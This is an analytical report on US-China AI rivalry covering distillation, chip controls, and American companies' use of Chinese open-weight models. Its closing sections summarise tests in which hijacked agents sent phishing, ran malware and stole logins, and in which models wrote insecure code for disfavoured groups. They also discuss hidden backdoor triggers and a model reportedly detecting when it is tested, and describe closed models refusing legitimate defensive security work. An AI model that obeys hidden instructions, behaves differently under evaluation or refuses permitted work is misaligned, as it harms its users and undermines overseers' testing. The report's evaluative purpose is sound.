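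Beren (2026) disagrees in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*. He thinks frontier models' answers are far from the main source of Chinese progress, though he accepts that they are a good way to get a new model started on reasoning. The agencies counted billions of tokens, but developers train large models on trillions, so most of a model's general knowledge can't come from copied text. A relatively small set of worked solutions can still teach a model a lot about how to reason.

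Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is better evidence for Beren's side. Claude blocks requests for advanced attacks, so Zhipu probably had to develop much of the model's skill at writing exploits on its own.

Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that distillation through fake accounts breaks the American companies' terms of service, but that export controls don't cover it. Anthropic wants Congress to state that the practice is illegal, which would directly benefit the company because the labs it accuses sell much cheaper models. Fortune (2026) also notes that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. The settlement is awkward for Anthropic but irrelevant to whether Alibaba copied Claude.

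### What each route is worth

On compute alone, Chinese models should be about 13 months behind, according to researchers cited by 80,000 Hours, when in fact they are about six and a half. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, and 80,000 Hours likens the effect to having four times as many chips. These figures fit together if every doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months, and

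lag from compute = 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio).

Having four times as many chips removes two doublings, or 6.5 months. The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of closing each route.

| Situation | Compute ratio | Lag from compute | Lag after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 16 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| No distillation | 16 | 13 months | 13 months |
| No American chips | 48 | 18 months | 12 months |
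| Neither | 48 | 18 months | 18 months |

On these numbers, Washington could get a 12-month lead, the low end of what Anthropic wants, by completely closing either route. It is unlikely to do so, and the chips already in China would keep working for years. The table may also overstate the effect of distillation, because good engineers, published research and more efficient methods could account for part of the six and a half months that compute doesn't explain.

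Followers seem to become efficient very quickly. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the compute needed to match an existing model may fall 60-fold in a year. At that rate, a lab with a sixteenth of the compute would be about eight months behind (log 16 ÷ log 60 = 0.68 years), so distillation would explain little of how followers keep up. A critic replied that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Distillation may also be one of the ways followers save compute, in which case the two explanations overlap.

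Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added to the doubts about compute on December 4. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A big Chinese company could perform that many operations in nine or ten months with 10,000 H200s, if each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40% of its peak. The 750 chips that a foreign data centre can rent to Chinese companies without a licence would need more than ten years.

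Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, and each one uses chips. A lab short of compute might have enough for the final training run and still fall behind because it could test fewer ideas. It would also struggle to serve as many customers. But good algorithms can leak through papers, departing staff and distillation, so a lead based on them is harder to protect than a lead in chips.

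### The case for selling

Huang, David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick have all supported selling China chips that are good but not the best. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the idea was to sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, so a Chinese lab that can buy them has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. Huawei then loses customers whose revenue and feedback would help it improve, while Nvidia can put its Chinese revenue into the next generation of chips. China also stays dependent on a supplier whose sales Washington can cut off.

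On this view, if Washington bans the sales, it helps Huawei more than any subsidy could. Castellano (2026) puts the value of this opening at $70 billion in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*. A stronger Huawei could later sell to the rest of the world too, and American controls on Nvidia would not stop it.

This argument is weak for the next year or two, because Huawei is held back more by shortages of memory and advanced manufacturing than by a lack of customers. It could probably sell every chip it can make even if Nvidia were in the market. American buyers are also short of chips. Amazon doesn't expect to meet demand for computing this year or next, so buyers elsewhere will take most of the chips Nvidia can't sell in China. The argument is stronger over a decade, since a guaranteed home market would help Huawei pay for the factories it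 lacks.

The bigger problem is that Washington can't keep China dependent on American chips if Beijing won't let them in. Beijing was funding a domestic chip industry for years before the controls began, and when Trump offered the H200, it held most of the chips at the border. But Beijing evidently agrees with Huang that imports would hurt Chinese chipmakers, which is some evidence that he is right about the market.

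Controls may also have pushed China towards open-weight models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers forked (made their own copies of) software projects related to language models around major American policy announcements. Weekly forks rose by 0.143 per project for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that need less compute. The rise for Chinese projects is only about one extra copy per project every seven weeks, and other events could explain the association. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that Beijing was promoting open-source AI before the chip controls. If they are right about the effect of the controls, measures that protect the American lead in capability may be weakening its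 lead in foreign users.

Chinese executives mostly say the chip shortage hurts. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, told a conference in Beijing that the gap with America might be widening, and the head of Alibaba's Qwen models put the chance of beating OpenAI at 20% or less, according to The White Box's *US China war guide for 2026 part two*. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Another executive, whom Anthropic doesn't name, called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that importing them would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Executives may exaggerate a shortage to excuse poor results or win subsidies, but they also risk worrying their investors by admitting to one.

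Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, and Senator Jim Banks says it spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill to give American buyers first claim on its chips. The New York Times found that Sacks held stakes in 449 AI-related companies while he shaped policy, though he says ethics officials approved. Anthropic may find chips easier to get if its Chinese competitors can't buy them.

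Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, has been investigated over whether it diverted chips to China. Evidence of diversion would strengthen the case for tighter enforcement of export controls, but it would not by itself refute Huang's economic argument.

Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking exported chips, and the Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures will probably become law. Huawei would then face even less American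 competition in China, and its output in 2027 and 2028 should show whether a lack of customers had been limiting its production.

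## What happens when American companies build on Chinese models

American companies have been adopting Chinese models. Most do it to save money, and many send nothing to China. Whether this weakens the United States depends largely on how they use the models.

### Four kinds of reliance

A company can call a Chinese developer's API, run downloaded weights on American servers, train a Chinese model further to make its own product, or sign a commercial partnership with the developer. The developer's benefit varies a lot across these arrangements.

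| Kind of use | Money for the developer | Data for the developer | Skill and influence | How hard it is to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese API | A fee for every request | Everything in the requests | It learns what customers want and where its model fails | Usually easy, but the developer keeps the data |
| Downloaded weights on US servers | None, unless the licence requires it | None | A better reputation, and more engineers who know its models | Often easy |
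| Product built on a Chinese base model | None, unless the licence requires it | None, if the product runs outside China | Its model's habits reach the product's users | Slow, because the company must retrain and retest on another base |
| Commercial partnership | Whatever the contract sets | Whatever the contract allows | Its engineers work directly with the customer's | Slow, because there is a contract to end as well as a model to replace |

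Security officials' clearest complaint is about the API. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China found that DeepSeek's service sent Americans' data to China, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. Companies can avoid this without owning servers by having American firms run the models for them. Featherless, a San Francisco company, offers access to about 30,000 models, and its founder says the Chinese ones are popular, according to WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*. Samm Sacks, a China technology specialist quoted by Semafor, argues that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, regardless of who made the model. That is right about where the data goes, but a model on a safe server could still give bad answers.

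A download also helps a Chinese lab fairly little compared with some of what American companies sell it. Data-labelling firms in the United States reportedly earn about $500 million a year selling Chinese labs training data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Those sales directly help the labs build better models.

### What the House investigation found

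The most detailed public evidence on American users comes from *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published on November 20, 2026. Their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and to DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff, who also read internal evaluations of the models. The committees received classified briefings and consulted officials, academics, cybersecurity executives and frontier AI developers. American developers have an interest in how Congress treats their Chinese competitors.

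The committees call the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive". All three had been publicly linked to Chinese models before they received letters, so their cases show how companies use these models but not how many do.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers. They help power a customer service assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another version summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The assistant uses 13 models, according to the Lowy Institute, so Qwen may not have handled all of its traffic. Airbnb's chief executive had said the assistant relied heavily on Qwen, but in November the company said it overwhelmingly uses American models and only a few Chinese ones, according to the Hong Kong financial site etnet. By then Airbnb had less reason to publicise its use of Qwen, because the Trump administration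 was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese AI.

Anysphere makes Cursor, a popular coding tool. In March it released Composer 2, a coding model that it said could compete with the best from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). Anysphere had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but this became public only after an independent developer recognised the base model. The company has since told the House committees investigating it that it will "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. It also has a commercial reason to do so. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Anysphere in August at a valuation of $60 billion, and Cursor has been helping to train Grok.

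DoorDash gave the committees the best evidence about how hard it is to stop using Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash said it could switch most of its other uses almost immediately. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, and the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families in what it called a "non-trivial" way, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 in computing and serving. All 25 could have cost as little as $125,000 in total, a tiny sum for a company of DoorDash's size. The real total may be much higher, but the number of families is a poor measure of how much the company relies on them.

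Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. This kind of use is hard to track because a company can download a model without a contract or an invoice.

Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley (2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*) that companies will "as always" ignore security to save money. DoorDash's account doesn't fit this very well, since the company says it treats all model output as untrusted and checks the model files for tampering. But a company answering a congressional inquiry would naturally describe itself as careful.

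### Market share and price

The most widely quoted figure for American use of Chinese models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of competing models. *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Chinese models handled about 60% of the tokens US companies sent through the service in July 2026, up from less than 10% a year earlier. The House report's figure, cited in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), is slightly different. In August, 60% of American requests went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, so the Chinese share that month must have been below 60%.

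These figures don't show that most American AI use relies on Chinese models. OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to compare models and switch between them, and they are unusually likely to look for low prices. The data leave out a bank that buys directly from Anthropic, which makes the Chinese share look too high. They also leave out a company that runs Qwen on its own servers, which is why the House committees say router data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models. Nobody has good enough data to say which omission is larger.

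A share of tokens is also very different from a share of revenue. American models cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, according to the House report. If Chinese models handle 60% of tokens and American models handle the rest, then

Chinese share of spending = 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × price ratio).

Chinese models would get about 5% of the spending if American models cost 30 times as much, and about 12% if they cost 11 times as much.

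The price gap between American and Chinese models depends on which models are compared. In July, according to Fortune, a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable, $4.40 from Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Fable was about 11 times as expensive as GLM-5.2 and 57 times as expensive as DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The difference in the final bill is probably smaller than the difference in price per token. PixelMind AI summarises a CNBC test in which a full set of evaluation tasks cost $4,811 on Claude, $1,071 on DeepSeek and $948 on Kimi. By this second-hand account, Claude cost only about five times as much as the others. One likely explanation is that the Chinese models used more tokens to do the same work. If so, a 60% share of tokens also exaggerates how much of the work they do.

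A fivefold saving is still enough to make a company switch. Coinbase's chief executive said the cryptocurrency exchange had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM. Fortune reported that the startup Lindy had dropped Anthropic's tools altogether for DeepSeek's. The savings grow as companies use more AI agents, which can use many tokens on a single task. Control matters too. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility", while it could adapt open-weight ones however it liked.

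Many companies have replaced American models with Chinese ones for only some of their work. DoorDash's automatic code reviewer, for example, sends simpler tasks to Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, and harder ones to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to ComplexDiscovery.

### Whether cheap models could erode the American lead

The House committees fear that cheap Chinese models could win users, and that engineers could then build their tools and habits around them. American labs could lose the revenue they need to develop better models. The committees fear that once American customers have few alternatives, Chinese developers could tighten their licences or Beijing could restrict the next release.

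Good evidence shows that cheap models attract users, but there is little evidence that they lock users in. The Chinese share on OpenRouter rose so quickly because American customers could easily stop using American models, and they could presumably drop Chinese ones just as easily. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, calls the present dependence "shallow" and says that moving a Chinese model onto American chips takes days rather than years. She would worry more if users built up customised models, tools and trained engineers around Chinese models faster than they could switch to others.

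USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, describes a slower route to an advantage. Chinese companies put cheap open models into factories and robots and collect specialised data that American labs can't easily get, which helps improve the next models. That could work well inside China. But when American companies run the weights on their own servers, the developer never receives their data, so Alibaba, for example, learns nothing about customer service from Airbnb's 250,000 daily summaries.

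American labs are already losing some revenue. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) lists five motives for China's strategy, including undermining American labs' income, prestige and influence. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) similarly suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's business looks less secure if customers can get about 90% of the ability for a fraction of the price.

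But not every token that goes to a Chinese model is a lost American sale. A company might have an AI model summarise every customer call at DeepSeek's price but not at Fable's. While computing power is scarce, American labs also have more demand than they can easily serve, so they can replace some of the customers they lose. Lost sales would affect Google less than OpenAI and Anthropic, because Google can pay for AI research out of advertising, while the other two depend much more on selling access to their models. A lasting price war could therefore hurt two of the three leading American labs without ending American leadership.

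Licences have begun to tighten. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with it, so some of their customers' money may eventually reach China. Meta's Llama licence also has a restrictive commercial clause. Sharma says Moonshot's revenue from its paid API has reportedly tripled since the model's release. Stanford HAI is unsure whether any of the ways Chinese developers earn money from open models will last. The committees say the leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with state support, which gives them a strong reason to raise prices.

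If one Chinese developer raises its prices, its customers can switch to several Chinese rivals as well as American ones. Only Beijing could make all the Chinese developers tighten their terms at once. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, think the government is moving towards a system in which developers release basic models freely, put frontier models through a security review and keep the most sensitive ones in China. American companies mostly use Chinese models for routine work, and under this system Beijing would restrict the models suited to that work last.

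If Chinese releases stopped completely, American users could keep running the models they had already downloaded, but they would gradually fall behind competitors with newer ones. Sharma is right that the leverage comes from the next release. For the companies in the House report, losing access to new Chinese models would probably mean higher bills and a few months of engineering work. The loss would be more serious if Chinese competition had first driven American developers out of the cheap end of the market, but that hasn't happened.

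### The comparison with Huawei

Moolenaar and Garbarino see a precedent in Chinese telecoms equipment. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE threatened American telephone networks. Small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to pay for a programme to "rip and replace" it. Sharma reports that Congress first provided $1.9 billion, then another $3 billion as approved costs rose to $4.98 billion, and that the work was still unfinished after six years.

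The comparison with Huawei is strongest on price. A small carrier could save money by buying from Huawei, but this created a risk for the whole country that no single carrier had much reason to consider. The same could be true of an American startup that chooses Kimi.

The comparison with Huawei equipment is much weaker on the cost of removal. To replace a Huawei radio, a carrier has to buy one from another supplier and send someone up a tower to install it. To replace an AI model, a company points its software to a different model and tests the results. DoorDash thinks it could do this almost immediately in most cases, though one replacement would take six months and may be expensive.

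AI models may be harder to find, though. The committees point out that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products without saying where it came from. Cursor's customers, for example, could have depended on a Chinese model without knowing it when they used Composer 2. The Wire China reported in 2025 that some users suspected a link between SWE-1.5, a coding model from the American startup Cognition, and Zhipu's GLM-4.5. Zhipu declined to comment and Cognition did not respond. If Washington ever needed companies to stop using a particular model, identifying the products that contain it could take longer than replacing it.

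Sharma thinks Americans have drawn the wrong lesson from Huawei. She writes that there is no publicly confirmed case of China using a backdoor in Huawei's equipment for state espionage, and that Huawei's power came from being the supplier customers had to return to. Supplying the weights alone doesn't put a Chinese lab in that position, but the lab gets closer if the customer also uses Chinese chips, cloud services and training. The three American companies in the House report don't seem to be buying that whole package, and two of them, Airbnb and DoorDash, got the model for free.

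### What American users gain

American companies benefit financially from Chinese models. A Chinese developer pays to train a model, sometimes with help from the Chinese government, and an American company can then use it by paying only to run it. Anysphere could spend its money on turning Kimi K2.5 into a better coding tool instead of training a base model from scratch. American hosts also earn money by running Chinese models, on chips they probably bought from Nvidia.

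Building on Chinese models helps some American companies and hurts others. Nearly 200 startups have opposed broad restrictions, saying they would raise costs and strengthen the big closed labs, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Dell backed an industry letter in July in favour of open-weight models. Several of them sell the chips, servers or cloud services needed to run such models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that compete with the free ones, though Anthropic's Amodei said he opposed a blanket ban.

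Defenders against hacking have a further reason to want models they control, because a company that has already downloaded a model's weights doesn't need a provider's approval to use it in an emergency. Hugging Face reportedly used GLM-5.2 to investigate after OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, because closed American models had refused to help. Investigating an attack can require the same detailed work with malicious code as carrying one out, so safeguards against attackers can also block defenders. Moolenaar and Garbarino recognised the general problem that month, and the House Homeland Security Committee said it was examining whether American defenders had to choose between "expensive or restricted" American models and cheap Chinese ones.

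The example supports having a capable open-weight model available, but the model doesn't have to be Chinese. Hugging Face could have used an American model if a good enough one had existed.

### Building an American alternative

American companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab, have released open-weight models, but Uren thinks they aren't as good as the Chinese ones. In the most recent independent ranking that the House committees reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models.

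The committees propose a national programme to close this gap. It would give American developers public computing power, shared testing facilities and lawful access to the outputs of American frontier models for training. Federal agencies would then buy services based on the resulting models, which would guarantee developers some customers.

Building a useful American open-weight model looks achievable. Zhipu and MiniMax build theirs with a small fraction of Anthropic's compute spending, so it doesn't require a frontier lab's budget. An American model of similar design would also cost about the same to run as a Chinese one, because a server in Virginia uses the same electricity whoever trained the weights. And it might not have to beat every Chinese model to win users, since gpt-oss has been downloaded far more than Kimi K2 Thinking, which is more capable.

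Good weights alone would not be enough. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute wants American developers to also release the surrounding tools, including software for running the models efficiently and instructions for deploying them. China is trying to build a similar set of tools around Huawei's chips. According to KrASIA, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, says American labs also face more restrictions on training data than foreign labs do. Loosening those restrictions would help open-weight models, but it would also help Meta's other AI products.

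However, an American alternative would protect users from dependence on Chinese models much better than it would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from losing revenue to competition. If DoorDash replaced Kimi with a free American model, it would pay Anthropic no more than before. Anthropic might even lose more customers to a good American model, because it would attract companies that now avoid Chinese models for political reasons.

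The plan for lawful access would sharpen the conflict by allowing American open-weight developers to do, with permission, something close to the distillation that OpenAI and Anthropic accuse Chinese labs of. Uren expects the two companies' lobbyists to be horrified. They would have a reasonable objection as well as a selfish one, because Chinese labs could download the finished American model and learn from it for free, which means Washington would be helping the labs it is trying to slow down with chip controls.

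American open-weight models also pose a safety problem, because their developers can't take back published weights any more than Chinese developers can. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, but users can often remove a model's safeguards. Federal support for models that are good at customer service and ordinary programming would carry much less risk than support for a model that, like Mythos Preview, can write exploits. But programming ability is hard to separate from the ability to write exploits, because a model that understands software well enough to repair it has learned much of what it needs to attack it.

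## How a foreign model could harm its user, and what tests have found

Companies that use Chinese models could probably replace most of them within months, but a model can do damage in the meantime. It might expose company data, give slanted answers, write insecure code or follow a stranger's instructions. Researchers have tested for most of these problems, and the results vary a lot among Chinese models.

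Many companies protect themselves by running the weights on their own servers. This stops data from flowing to China, but it doesn't change what the developer trained into the model.

### Data that reaches the developer

When someone uses a Chinese developer's app or API, their requests go to the developer's computers. Remler (2026) explains in *Red Lines*, a report for the Washington think tank CNAS, that this could matter more than it would with an American company because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with" intelligence work. Companies can't appeal to an independent court. Storing the data outside China only partly reduces the risk, because the leading developers reserve the right to share data within the company and say they will comply with government requests.

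The public evidence shows that Beijing could access this data, but not that it has. The security firm Feroot found links in DeepSeek's web login page to the infrastructure of China Mobile, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company. Carelessness could also expose data. In January 2025, another security firm, Wiz, found an exposed DeepSeek database, according to VentureBeat.

An API also gives the developer control over the answers. Customers can't check which model replied or whether the server altered the reply, so a developer could in principle treat one customer differently from everyone else.

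Running the weights on one's own servers removes both risks, as long as the surrounding software doesn't send data elsewhere. Remler warns that Chinese models inside American coding tools may process millions of fragments of American companies' code each day, though he accepts that a locally hosted model doesn't send that code to China.

Renting the model from an American cloud company has the same effect, but the company may not have tested it. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler's August article in Just Security, reports that Microsoft is the only major provider that has publicly claimed to have tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that it hasn't evaluated the models it doesn't sell directly, and leaves that to the customer.

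### Political slant

In 2025 CAISI asked DeepSeek's models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. It found that their answers repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models' answers did. CAISI later ran a larger version of the test on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking.

| Model | Release | Party talking points, asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
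|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | May 2025 | 25.7% | 15.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (larger test) | November 2025 | About 26% | 7% |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models scored between 1.4% and 3.6%, according to Remler. The figures don't support his conclusion that Chinese models are moving closer to the party line with every new release. DeepSeek's models became much more slanted in four months, but Kimi K2 Thinking, released more than five months after R1-0528, was about as slanted in Chinese, and CAISI found little censorship when it asked the questions in Spanish or Arabic. The first DeepSeek-R1 repeated fewer party talking points in English than the American models did.

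The harm this does depends on how the model is used. A customer service assistant rarely has to discuss Tiananmen Square, but a history tutor or a tool that summarises foreign news might do so every day. The slant can also extend to topics beyond China. Estonia's foreign intelligence service found that DeepSeek-R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states.

American models can be slanted too. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, discusses DeepSeek alongside Grok, an American model. Someone who dislikes Grok's politics can switch to another American model, but switching from DeepSeek to another Chinese model may not help much, because Chinese regulations require every developer to respect "core socialist values".

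Self-hosting a model doesn't remove its slant. When researchers used DeepSeek-V3 through Microsoft's cloud, it still followed Chinese censorship on Taiwan and Tiananmen. The owner of a downloaded copy can train it to stop refusing questions, but finding and correcting every slanted answer is much harder.

### Insecure code

A model can also write software that works but leaves an opening for attackers. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American security company CrowdStrike, tested whether politics makes this more likely. The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied an irrelevant phrase saying who the code was for. They ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, one of which left the phrase out, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model tested. Another AI model then judged the code. It was right about whether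 the code was vulnerable in 91% of a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored.

In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt didn't say who the code was for. When the prompt said it was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%. That is a 43% increase, or about eight more flawed programs in every hundred, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

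The Tibet result is weak evidence by itself. Each phrase produced only 250 answers, so the comparison is between about 48 flawed programs and 68. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 3% of comparisons, or about three or four of 120 phrases. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, all led to significantly worse code, since Beijing censors all three subjects and that pattern is unlikely to arise by chance.

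CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek taught its R1 model to write insecure code, though VentureBeat wrote that DeepSeek was "weaponizing" Chinese regulation. CrowdStrike suggests that political training taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this made the model's work for those groups worse in general. It found the same bias, often stronger, in a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, so a company could pick a model with an American base and still get the flaw.

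In May 2026 the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) reports that the vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130% when the prompt said the code was for a US government agency. The scores of MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rose less (20% for one and 5% for the other), Kimi K2.5's didn't change, and Claude's fell by 18%. According to Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*, a Chinese model, Kimi, had the lowest vulnerability score of all five.

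The 130% figure should be treated with caution. Booz Allen ran 3,389 tests but could score only 1,016 of them, because the models refused so many tasks. That averages seven or eight scored tests for each pairing of the five models with the 27 descriptions of the user. The firm repeated its key tests up to 15 times, which is still not many. It also tested only one American model, an expensive closed one, so the results can't show whether a cheap American open-weight model would have done better than Qwen.

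Booz Allen also overstates its results on refusals. It gave the models mock US government tasks that Beijing would dislike, such as building a tip line for Chinese whistleblowers, along with matching tasks about Russia. It says every Chinese model refused the China version and completed the Russia version "in all cases". But its own chart shows average refusal rates on the China-related tasks of 80% for MiniMax, 54% for Qwen, 32% for Kimi and 8% for DeepSeek, compared with 2% for Claude. The firm sells AI evaluation to the government and recommends banning Chinese models from government systems and critical infrastructure.

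In CrowdStrike's tests, the same prompt could get a refusal on one run and flawed code on the next, so a company that tries each prompt only once before approving a model could easily miss the problem. Self-hosting doesn't help, since CrowdStrike got its results from the raw weights. The best protection is to security-test the finished code, which is sensible with any model.

### Resistance to manipulation

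Outsiders can also use a model to harm the company that runs it. In a jailbreak, the person typing tricks the model into doing something it was trained to refuse. In agent hijacking, the attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email. Hijacking is usually worse for the company, because an agent with access to staff mailboxes could send out passwords without anyone at the company doing anything wrong.

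CAISI tested three of DeepSeek's 2025 models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4, and found the DeepSeek models much easier to jailbreak and hijack. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

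The 12-fold difference is a ratio, so it gives little information about how often attacks succeed, and other tests found smaller ratios. In a test that Remler cites, 77% of hidden instructions worked on DeepSeek-R1 and 27% worked on OpenAI's o1-preview. DeepSeek was almost three times as easy to hijack in that test, but the American model was also too vulnerable to be trusted with sensitive work.

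CAISI got a much more mixed result in July 2026, when it tested Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It collected 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, used a practice set to find the best one for each model and situation, and hid that attack in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of these attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to invent new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than the other open-weight models in the test, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

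It also refused most of 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of CAISI's ten exploit-writing tasks, which had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

The comparison was a little unfair to GLM-5.2, because the American models ran with their companies' extra filters and GLM-5.2 ran with none. Testing it without filters is realistic for a company that downloads the weights and adds nothing. A more careful company could add its own filters, limit what an agent can open, and require a person to approve anything the agent sends. Running the model locally does nothing by itself to stop hijacking.

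A month after the GLM-5.2 results, Remler wrote in Just Security that Chinese safeguards were "consistently weak" and that no Chinese model would come close to passing a good set of standards. He is right about jailbreaks of DeepSeek and about help with exploits, but GLM-5.2 shows that a Chinese developer can make a model much harder to hijack. CAISI's earlier findings against DeepSeek are also more credible because it published this result.

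### Hidden triggers

The most frightening possibility is a deliberate backdoor, in which the developer trains a model to behave normally until it receives a particular input and then do something harmful. Nobody has publicly shown that a released Chinese model contains one. Booz Allen found no backdoors in the code the models wrote, and says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Governments may know more than they have published, since the November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China has a classified annex.

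Researchers have found that particular words in a prompt can change a model's behaviour. When CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code for Falun Gong, the model refused 45% of the time. In some of those cases, it wrote a detailed plan in its reasoning before giving a one-line refusal. The refusals came from the model's weights, not from a filter on DeepSeek's website. They look like censorship rather than sabotage, but they show that training can make a model react to particular words in ways that ordinary programming tests would miss.

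Ordinary testing can't rule out a backdoor, for two reasons. First, a clean result only limits how often something goes wrong. If a tester tries *n* typical prompts and sees no bad behaviour, then with 95% confidence

rate of bad behaviour < 3 ÷ *n*, approximately.

Even if a model answers 30,000 test prompts without a failure, its true failure rate could still be almost 0.01%. At that rate, a system handling 80,000 exchanges a day, like Airbnb's assistant, could fail about eight times a day.

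Second, that limit applies only to prompts like the ones in the test, and anyone planting a backdoor would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try. Testers can't check every possible trigger. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10²⁵ possible five-token sequences, and trying a million of them every second would take about 300 billion years. Inspecting the model's weights doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can yet work out from those billions of numbers everything the model will do.

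Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Anzen Research, a little-known auditing group, reports that Kimi K3 almost always detected that it was being tested, even when it did nothing wrong.

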